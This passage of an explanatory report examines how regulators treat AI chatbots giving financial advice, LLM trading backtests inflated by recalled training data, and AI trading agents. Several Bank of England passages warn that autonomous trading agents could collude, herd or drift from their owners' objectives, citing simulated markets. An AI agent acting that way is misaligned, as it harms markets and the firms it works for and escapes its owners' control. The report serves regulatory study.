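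A specialised app is harder for a customer to judge. The FCA thinks a language model deployed specifically to give financial advice probably falls inside the perimeter. But the FCA also told a business, in informal advice published in 2025 by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, that an app's owner has to work out whether it needs authorisation, with the help of an FCA manual. If the owner gets this wrong, its customers may be no better off than chatbot users, because the Ombudsman's warning also covers unregulated firms. Customers can look up the owner in the FCA's Firm Checker before relying on the app.

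Responsibility is hardest to trace when a chatbot is connected to a regulated firm. If a pension provider shares its data with ChatGPT and a customer asks the chatbot about their pension, the provider supplies the figures and OpenAI's model writes the recommendation. Mills expects such arrangements to make responsibility less clear. They are already available in other countries, such as Bajaj Broking's connection in India.

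### Whether a general chatbot gives regulated advice

A company needs FCA authorisation if it carries on a listed activity, in relation to a listed kind of investment, by way of business. Mills explains "by way of business" as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. The test depends on what a company does, so it applies equally to a bank, a technology firm or, in Mills's example, a dentist.

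The FCA says general chatbots "aren't set up" to help people with financial advice or decisions, and that people who use them are not receiving regulated advice. Its perimeter report lists general-purpose models under issues outside the perimeter, not under changes the FCA wants to the perimeter. In the report, the FCA says its aim for these models is that people understand what it regulates and what it does not.

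Gareth Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). He points out that the FCA itself accepts that people increasingly use these models to make investment decisions, and that the answers can be misleading or out of date. He writes that the conclusion that this is still not regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny". He and his colleagues tested the matter by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. He also acknowledges "genuine legal complications".

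His doubt has a good legal basis. The FCA's distinction depends on what a company built its tool for, but the legal test is what activity the company carries on. If a chatbot has a user's age and pension balance and tells the user to move the money into a named fund, the answer may be word for word what an adviser would have said. The Regulated Activities Order, which lists the activities that need a licence, covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Since 2018, most licensed firms have had a narrower definition, under which only a personal recommendation counts. Unlicensed companies still face the wider one, so on this point the law is stricter for an unlicensed AI company than for a bank.

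The FCA's best reply is probably the business test. An AI company may not be in the business of advising on investments, because it sells a general tool for producing text and advice on funds is one of thousands of things its users ask for. Similarly, a dentist who mentions a good fund to a patient isn't in that business. UK law also exempts some advice that an overseas firm gives to investors who approach it, which could help American AI companies.

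The FCA already accepts that a specialised model can give regulated advice, so the lack of a human adviser cannot settle whether a chatbot's recommendation is regulated. A company would therefore have a weaker defence if it argued that nobody there wrote or approved the recommendation.

The business argument also weakens as companies build features for financial questions. OpenAI's American preview, in which customers connect their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT, would be hard to describe as a general tool that people happen to use for their finances. Mills lists other arrangements that could have the same effect, including referral deals, paid placement and subscription tiers. He also said that continuous, adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice (Insurance Journal, 2026).

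The FCA's caution also has a practical justification. Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional regulated advice. If the FCA treated every personal answer about a fund as unlicensed advice, which is a criminal offence, AI companies might block questions about money altogether. Many people would then lose a free explanation of how pensions work and have nothing to replace it. This is a reason to change the law carefully, but it doesn't determine what the law now means. The FCA's view seems sound for explanations and general information but much less secure for a personal recommendation of a named fund, and only a court could settle the question.

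### What the Mills Review recommended

Mills wrote the review for the FCA's board after receiving 140 written submissions, and the FCA published it on 6 July 2026. The first of its seven recommendations is for the FCA to consider a study of general-purpose models outside its regulatory perimeter, to finish within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest.

Mills wants lawyers on the study to examine how the line between advice and guidance works in a conversation, when a general-purpose tool meets the business test, and how the rules on promoting and arranging investments apply when a conversation has no clear end. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or leave things as they are. Only the government and Parliament can move the perimeter.

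Mills did not recommend bringing general chatbots inside the regulatory perimeter. He judged the existing framework fit for purpose and wrote that the pace of AI does not mean the FCA should "rush to write rules". In the longer term he would give the FCA more powers, including direct use of the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a specific activity under rules without requiring full authorisation. That could suit chatbots, because a rule could, for example, cover how a tool presents a recommendation without requiring its maker to become a licensed adviser.

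He also proposed two ways to reduce the need for unregulated advice. If models become more capable and make fewer errors, the FCA could reconsider targeted support so that licensed firms can use AI on a more individual basis. A public-interest AI service could also help people manage their money.

Mills wants thresholds for intervention that rest on observed harm to consumers, market distortion or firms exploiting gaps in the rules, but the FCA's usual channels will miss most of the harm from general chatbots. People who lose money after following a general chatbot's advice mostly cannot complain to the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman has seen very few complaints about financial firms' own AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI*, and that number would stay low however badly general chatbots performed. The FCA would have to look for harm through consumer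 groups such as Citizens Advice, a charity, which report more complaints from people who sought financial advice from AI.

### The FCA's response

In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech on 19 October, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear, as Professional Adviser reported. She asked the companies behind general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when the tools produce financial information or advice, but set no deadline. EconoTimes reports that the FCA is taking six of the seven recommendations into its current work.

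Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change around AI (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)). Several of Mills's longer-term proposals need legislation, so they are presumably on hold. Her statement fits the FCA's general policy of relying on its existing rules and adding none specifically for AI.

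Disclaimers are easy to add and could correct a common misunderstanding, since only 40% of people in an FCA-commissioned survey knew that they would have no formal recourse after using a general AI tool for investment advice. Most of the young investors in the FCA's July survey already knew that AI can be inaccurate, and many still thought it fine to invest on its output alone, so another warning about accuracy would probably change little. A statement that users cannot go to the Ombudsman or claim compensation would be new to many of them. But the FCA is asking for disclaimers from companies it says it does not regulate, so for now their use depends largely on those companies' cooperation.

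If the FCA later asked for a change to the regulatory perimeter, it might wait a long time. In 2018 the competition authority recommended bringing investment consultants, who advise pension funds and other large investors, under FCA supervision. The government dropped the plan in May 2025, although the FCA still supports it.

The FCA has taken a firmer position on AI that acts on consumers' behalf. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, covers technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Technology companies could come within regulation as their products gain the ability to arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Under that approach, a chatbot that tells a customer to move a pension might remain outside regulation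 while an agent that carries out the move falls within it. This distinction is sensible up to a point, because customers have less chance to reconsider when an agent acts for them, but a customer who places the order personally soon after a chatbot's confident answer could lose just as much.

### What AI companies tell their users

AI companies' terms leave most of the risk with the user. In the terms of use in force in 2025, OpenAI told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Its usage policies of October 2025 also barred tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anthropic went further in its 2025 consumer terms, forbidding customers to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities or to give or receive advice about financial products. It also stated that it was not a registered investment adviser.

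A customer who asked Claude the pension question under those terms and acted on the answer would have broken the contract. Terms like these help a company argue that it isn't in the business of advising, but they don't change what an answer contains. A company also cannot escape a licensing law by having its customers agree that the law doesn't apply. The terms are also hard to reconcile with products that invite people to connect their investment accounts and ask about them.

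### The position in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to investment newsletters because they gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice.

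A chatbot that gives everyone the same general account of a company resembles a newsletter, but the publisher's exclusion would be a poor defence for one that reads a user's portfolio and suggests what to sell. The AI company could still argue, as it could in Britain, that advising on securities is not its business. The position is clearer for registered advisers who use a chatbot, because they owe their clients a fiduciary duty to act in their best interest whether a person or a program produced the recommendation.

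In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, proposed a rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology to steer investors. Firms would have had to eliminate, or neutralise the effect of, any conflict in which the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. The SEC had in mind cases such as an app that nudges customers to trade more often because the firm earns money on each trade. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would have done little about forecasts based on recalled data, because a model can repeat outcomes from its training even when the firm has no conflict of interest.

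In the European Union, the MiFID II directive defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about a transaction in financial instruments. A firm that gives such advice through an automated system is still responsible for making sure the advice is suitable. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reminded firms that their management is responsible for decisions made by people or by AI tools. In March 2025 it warned investors not to rely only on publicly available AI tools and to distrust promises of high returns. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance among its high-risk uses, but not investment advice.

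### Whether advertising rules would catch a recalled backtest

In March 2024 the SEC settled cases against two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over exaggerated claims about AI. The firms paid $400,000 between them. Delphia had falsely told clients that it fed their spending and social media data into its investment models. Both cases rested on claims to abilities or methods the firms did not have. A firm with an inflated backtest may be describing a real model and a real calculation, so the SEC would need a different argument.

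The SEC could use its marketing rule, which restricts how registered advisers advertise hypothetical performance, including backtests. Advisers must have policies to ensure that the figures are relevant to the audience's financial situation and aims, and must give readers enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations. When it adopted the rule, the SEC said that advisers generally could not meet these conditions in advertisements for a mass audience, so ordinary investors should see few advertised backtests from registered advisers, sound or unsound.

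Suppose an adviser tests a stock-picking model on data from 2016 to 2025 and shows wealthy clients a return of 20% a year. The model's training cutoff is December 2025, so it could have recalled the outcome of every trade. Clients can't understand the main limitation of the result unless they know the cutoff, so an adviser who knew this and left the cutoff out would probably breach the rule. The rule doesn't require a test on data from after the cutoff.

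In August 2023 the SEC fined Titan, an investment adviser, over a comparable omission. Titan had advertised annualised returns of up to 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy without telling readers that the figure assumed the results of the first three weeks would continue for a whole year. Failing to disclose a model's training cutoff is a subtler omission, and an adviser who had never heard of recall could make it in good faith. The rule doesn't cover some one-to-one presentations to investors in private funds, where quantitative strategies are common, though laws against fraud still apply. It also doesn't cover a software company that sells a trading program without being an investment adviser.

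The EU's test for simulated past performance is even less likely to catch the problem. A firm must base the simulation on the actual past performance of the same or closely related instruments and warn that past performance is not a reliable guide to the future. A recalled backtest can use accurate prices and still show inflated returns, because the model knew those prices when it chose the trades. The test doesn't cover what the model knew.

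Regulators could close much of the gap without a new law by stating what a fair description of a language-model backtest should include: the model version, its training cutoff, and separate results for dates after the cutoff. Firms are unlikely to volunteer this information, since most of the academic studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed did not include it.

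## Rules for trading firms and the response of financial stability bodies

Advertising rules don't apply to a backtest that a firm uses only to decide its own trades. In a bank, the main check on such a backtest is model risk management, the process for finding faulty models before they cause losses. A model here is any method that turns data into estimates, such as a credit score or a formula for pricing options. One team builds the model, colleagues outside the team validate it, staff monitor its results in use, and internal auditors check that each group did its job. Banks developed these checks for models that contain only data their builders chose, but a bank that buys access to a language model did not choose its training data.

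### A ten-year backtest in front of a validator

Suppose a bank's trading desk wants to trade shares on a language model's ratings of headlines. The model's training cutoff is December 2024, and the backtest covers 2016 to 2025. The desk chose its prompt using the first five years and kept the last five for a final check. Assume the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 0.4, recall raises the measured ratio to 2.2 in every year up to the cutoff, and volatility is constant. The measured ratio over the ten years is then (9 × 2.2 + 0.4) / 10, or about 2.0.

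The last five years would be a strong test of an ordinary statistical model, because its builders did not use them. The desk didn't use them either, but the language model's developer had already trained it on text from four of those years. The ratio for the last five years is (4 × 2.2 + 0.4) / 5 = 1.84, a little below the 2.2 of the first five. Most strategies do somewhat worse on new data, so a validator could reasonably take the small drop as a good sign.

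| Step | What staff do | Does it catch recall? |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Rerun the code and compare the figures | No, because the model recalls the same outcomes again |
| Data checks | Compare each headline's publication time with the simulated trade | No, but it catches headlines that arrive too early |
| Held-out years | Test on years the desk did not use | Only for years after the training cutoff |
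| Crisis years | Look at 2020 and 2022 separately | No, and recall may make these years look best |
| Comparison | Run a second model on the same headlines | Only if the second model could not recall the outcomes |
| Design review | Ask what data went into the model and why the method should work | Yes, if the reviewer asks about the language model's own training |
| Monitoring | Compare live results with the backtest | Yes, but slowly |
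| Internal audit | Check that the validator followed the bank's policy | Only if the policy mentions training cutoffs |

The design review is the best chance to detect recall before any money is at stake. A validator who asks for the training cutoff can split the backtest there and see a Sharpe ratio of 2.2 before it and 0.4 after it. A Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 1, so the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which is enough to delay approval but not to prove that recall caused the difference. The validator could then ask the model about share price moves, giving it only company names and dates, as Gao and colleagues did. This test is inexpensive and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

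If the strategy goes live, its Sharpe ratio should average 0.4. A standard one-sided test at the 5% level that treats the backtest's 2.0 as exact has about an even chance of detecting the shortfall after a year. Reaching an 80% chance takes about two years and five months, and the desk will probably have moved to a newer model by then. Changing models can also hide the problem. If the replacement has a cutoff of December 2025, it can recall all ten years, and rerunning the old backtest gives a ratio of 2.2. The new model then looks better than the old one although its skill is the same.

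### What American bank regulators left out

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that American banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's covering letter is SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC announced the guidance in Bulletin 2026-13.

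The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the familiar steps of testing, independent challenge, validation, monitoring and audit. But it applies only to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative (producing text or images) nor agentic (acting with some autonomy). The only reason the agencies give is that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". For now, they set no minimum controls for such tools and expect each bank to choose controls through its own risk management and governance practices.

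The exclusion matters less than it first appears, because the guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, whatever kind of model the bank uses, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that lost heavily on an untested trading agent could therefore not rely on the exclusion as a defence. An opinion piece in American Banker argues that the agencies left the technology out because it was changing too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because banks can do without controls.

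The fast pace of change in language models is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests for them, but a weaker reason to leave out independent validation and monitoring, which a bank can apply to any technology. The agencies may still address this omission. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they said they planned to ask the public for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

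The guidance also covers only part of some trading systems. Suppose a bank has a language model score headlines and feeds the scores into an ordinary regression that picks shares. The guidance covers the regression but not the language model. Testing the regression may include a critical assessment of the quality and relevance of its inputs, so a validator can ask whether the scores contain information from after the headlines were published. If the bank replaces the regression with an agent that chooses the trades itself, the validator no longer has that basis for asking.

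SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not apply to independent hedge funds or trading firms, where much of the experimentation probably happens. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that are erroneous or exceed preset limits. That rule can stop an agent from sending a million orders by mistake, but it doesn't require brokers to test whether the agent's forecasts are any good.

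### Algorithmic trading rules in the European Union

The EU's MiFID II directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. This definition covers a trading agent that places its own orders, but not an analyst who enters orders by hand, even if a chatbot's ratings determine every trade.

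RTS 6, a regulation that has applied since January 2018, sets out the detailed duties. Before using a new algorithm or substantially changing an old one, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. It must then launch the algorithm with preset limits, for example on the value and number of orders. Staff must be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and real-time alerts must reach them within five seconds of a problem. Each year the firm must test its systems against twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Its risk staff must also write a validation report for senior managers to approve, and the firm's internal auditors, if it has any, must review the report.

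Firms must record each material change to their software, including its date, its nature and who approved it. Supervisors can ask for details of firms' strategies, limits and tests.

A strategy built on recalled outcomes could meet nearly all these duties, because their main purpose is to prevent disorderly markets. A program with worthless forecasts can still send correct orders, stay within its limits and shut down on command, even as it loses the firm money.

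Firms must make sure that an algorithm keeps working effectively in stressed markets, and replaying March 2020 is an obvious way to test this. But a model that recalls the crash and the rebound might trade more sensibly in the replay than in a new crash. Wang's agents sold near the low in 2020 and so showed no such advantage, but other agents might. An invented crash with unfamiliar figures is a safer test for a language model than a famous real one.

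Under RTS 6, a firm also remains fully responsible when it buys software or hardware for algorithmic trading from a supplier. ESMA takes the same position on algorithms in a briefing for supervisors. A fund that runs an agent on an outside company's model therefore cannot pass responsibility for its orders to that company. The fund usually can't inspect the model's training data either, so it has to measure the model's recall itself or test on dates well after the model's stated cutoff.

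### The Bank of England's warnings

Even if each firm meets its own duties, many firms' agents can sell at the same moment. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, has paid increasing attention to this possibility.

Its officials have mostly described AI as a future risk. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told British MPs that the Bank did not then see a systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank of England indicated that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present a systemic risk. The Bank also rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, pointing to its scenario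 analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, gave the fullest account at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, suggested that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The review gives practitioners' views, so it offers little evidence about the retail customers who have connected agents to their brokerage accounts.

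The rest of her case is conjecture, and she worded it that way. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", she said, especially if their objectives drift from those their owners set. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden named three safeguards that such work could explore:

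- whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough
- whether an agent's objectives could include public policy goals
- whether regulators need a way to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models cause a crash

A market-wide stop would directly address simultaneous selling, but it could deepen a fall if it also stopped agents that were buying, as Kohli's simulated clients were before the 2008 low. A cap on combined selling would be more targeted, but regulators would need to see orders from many firms at once to enforce it.

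If the simulations use language models, agents placed in a scenario that resembles the 2008 crisis might recall what investors did then and repeat it, and researchers could mistake the result for how agents behave in crises generally. This is a conjecture too, but researchers could test it by running the same scenario with different dates and altered figures.

Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the Bank had signalled a need for AI-specific regulation, a potential shift after years of insisting that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden was more tentative in the speech itself, saying that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", that a human could not realistically check every action, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability "may be needed".

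Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech called *Principals and Agents*. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (the willingness of traders to buy and sell at steady prices). The best evidence that they could collude comes from simulated markets, such as those of Dou and colleagues.

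Hall had made a related argument in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), about what he called deep trading agents, neural networks that trade semi-autonomously and that their owners only partly understand. Reuters (2024) quoted his fear that such a network could learn "the value of actively amplifying an external shock". This concern applies most directly to a program that learns from its own profits, and less to a language model that learned from text and is prompted to trade.

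His remedies apply to both. In 2024 he wanted firms to train and test trading AI extensively alongside other agents in a closed environment, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*. Such tests would reveal more about herding than a backtest of one agent, because prices in a backtest don't react to what other agents do. In a later talk, summarised in the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, he added that the rules for human traders also need to work for AI agents.

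By late November the Financial Policy Committee had addressed the subject in its own assessment of financial stability. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee considered how markets might react when many agents respond to similar information, and warned of greater volatility and pressure on liquidity.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a theoretical paper for a Federal Reserve symposium in August, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) goes further than the Bank. He argues that AI agents may learn how people think while people remain unable to predict the agents, and he proposes separating markets so that some could still run on human decisions. His argument depends on nobody being able to interpret the agents, which he assumes rather than measures. If he is right, a validator's review of a model's design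 would also be much less useful.

### Reports by international bodies

On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. Such practices don't bind firms unless national regulators adopt them.

The FSB's November 2024 report on AI and financial stability identified four main weaknesses: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated trading, cyberattacks, and poor models, data or governance. Its evidence was strongest on suppliers, since it is easy to see that many firms use the same cloud companies, chips and models. It is much harder to observe whether this makes them trade alike. In October 2025, the FSB reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI, so regulators may not yet have the data to detect herding.

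The International Monetary Fund reported in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 that AI's share of patent applications related to algorithmic trading rose from 19% in 2017 to more than half in each year from 2020. It also found that exchange-traded funds that used AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. The AI funds also traded more during the turmoil of March 2020.

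These figures fit the fear that AI will speed up selling in a crisis, but they are weak evidence about language models. A patent does not show that anyone uses the invention, and the funds of 2020 relied on earlier kinds of machine learning. Funds that trade often in calm markets may well trade more in a crash, whatever technology they use. The IMF extrapolated from these facts when it warned of herd-like selling. Its suggestions included new circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp price moves, and more disclosure by investment firms that are not banks.

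The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for market regulators, published a consultation report on AI in capital markets in March 2025. Firms reported using AI for automated advice, algorithmic trading, research and surveillance. The report groups the risks into malicious use, faulty models and data, reliance on a few suppliers, and how people interact with AI. The uses listed are based on what firms and regulators told IOSCO, while many of the risks are ones they expect to arise.

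In guidance from 2021, IOSCO's members agreed that regulators should require firms to test AI continuously and, before launch, in an environment separate from the live market. For the pre-launch test, the guidance doesn't distinguish between replaying past data, which allows the model to rely on recall, and simulating trades at current prices, which prevents it.

### Whether existing duties already cover recall

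SR 26-2, RTS 6 and IOSCO's 2021 guidance do not mention recall or require a test on data from after the model's training cutoff, and Breeden did not mention the problem in her speech. Some existing duties would still cover recall on a sensible reading.

SR 11-7, the American guidance that the agencies have just withdrawn, had the clearest wording. It described back-testing as comparing forecasts with outcomes during a period "not used in model development". If development includes training the language model, a test on dates before the training cutoff is not a back-test, and only one year of the desk's ten-year result counts. SR 26-2 mentions back-testing only as an example and does not include that definition, though a bank can keep it in its own policy. The new guidance still lists "out-of-time testing", which means testing on a different period from the one used to build the model, and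 it treats understanding a supplier's development data as part of sound practice.

The test is meant to show how a model performs on outcomes that did not influence it, so "development" has to include the model's training. A trading desk could argue that the word covers only its own work of writing and adjusting the prompt, which is a natural reading for a bank that has never seen the training data. A regulator could settle the question with one sentence stating that development includes training.

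That argument is harder for British banks to make. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, has applied its own model risk principles since May 2024 to banks that use internal models to set their capital. The principles cover models with qualitative outputs, such as a rating of "good" or "bad", and do not exclude generative AI. They require independent validation but don't mention training cutoffs either.

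In Europe, the duty to record software changes could help if firms treat each new version of a language model as a material change. A supervisor who knew which version a firm had used in a backtest could look up its training cutoff and see which years the model might recall. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the firm would need to record the exact version.

Requiring firms to report results separately for dates before and after a model's training cutoff would be easier to justify than requiring them to pass a post-cutoff test before trading. Separate reporting would take little effort and would still let a firm start trading. A new model has too few months of data from after its cutoff for a test, and firms might respond to a test requirement by keeping older models with longer records. Where a bank uses a model before validation is complete, SR 26-2 already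 suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A trading desk could do the same with language models by starting with small positions and raising the limit only as live results accumulate.
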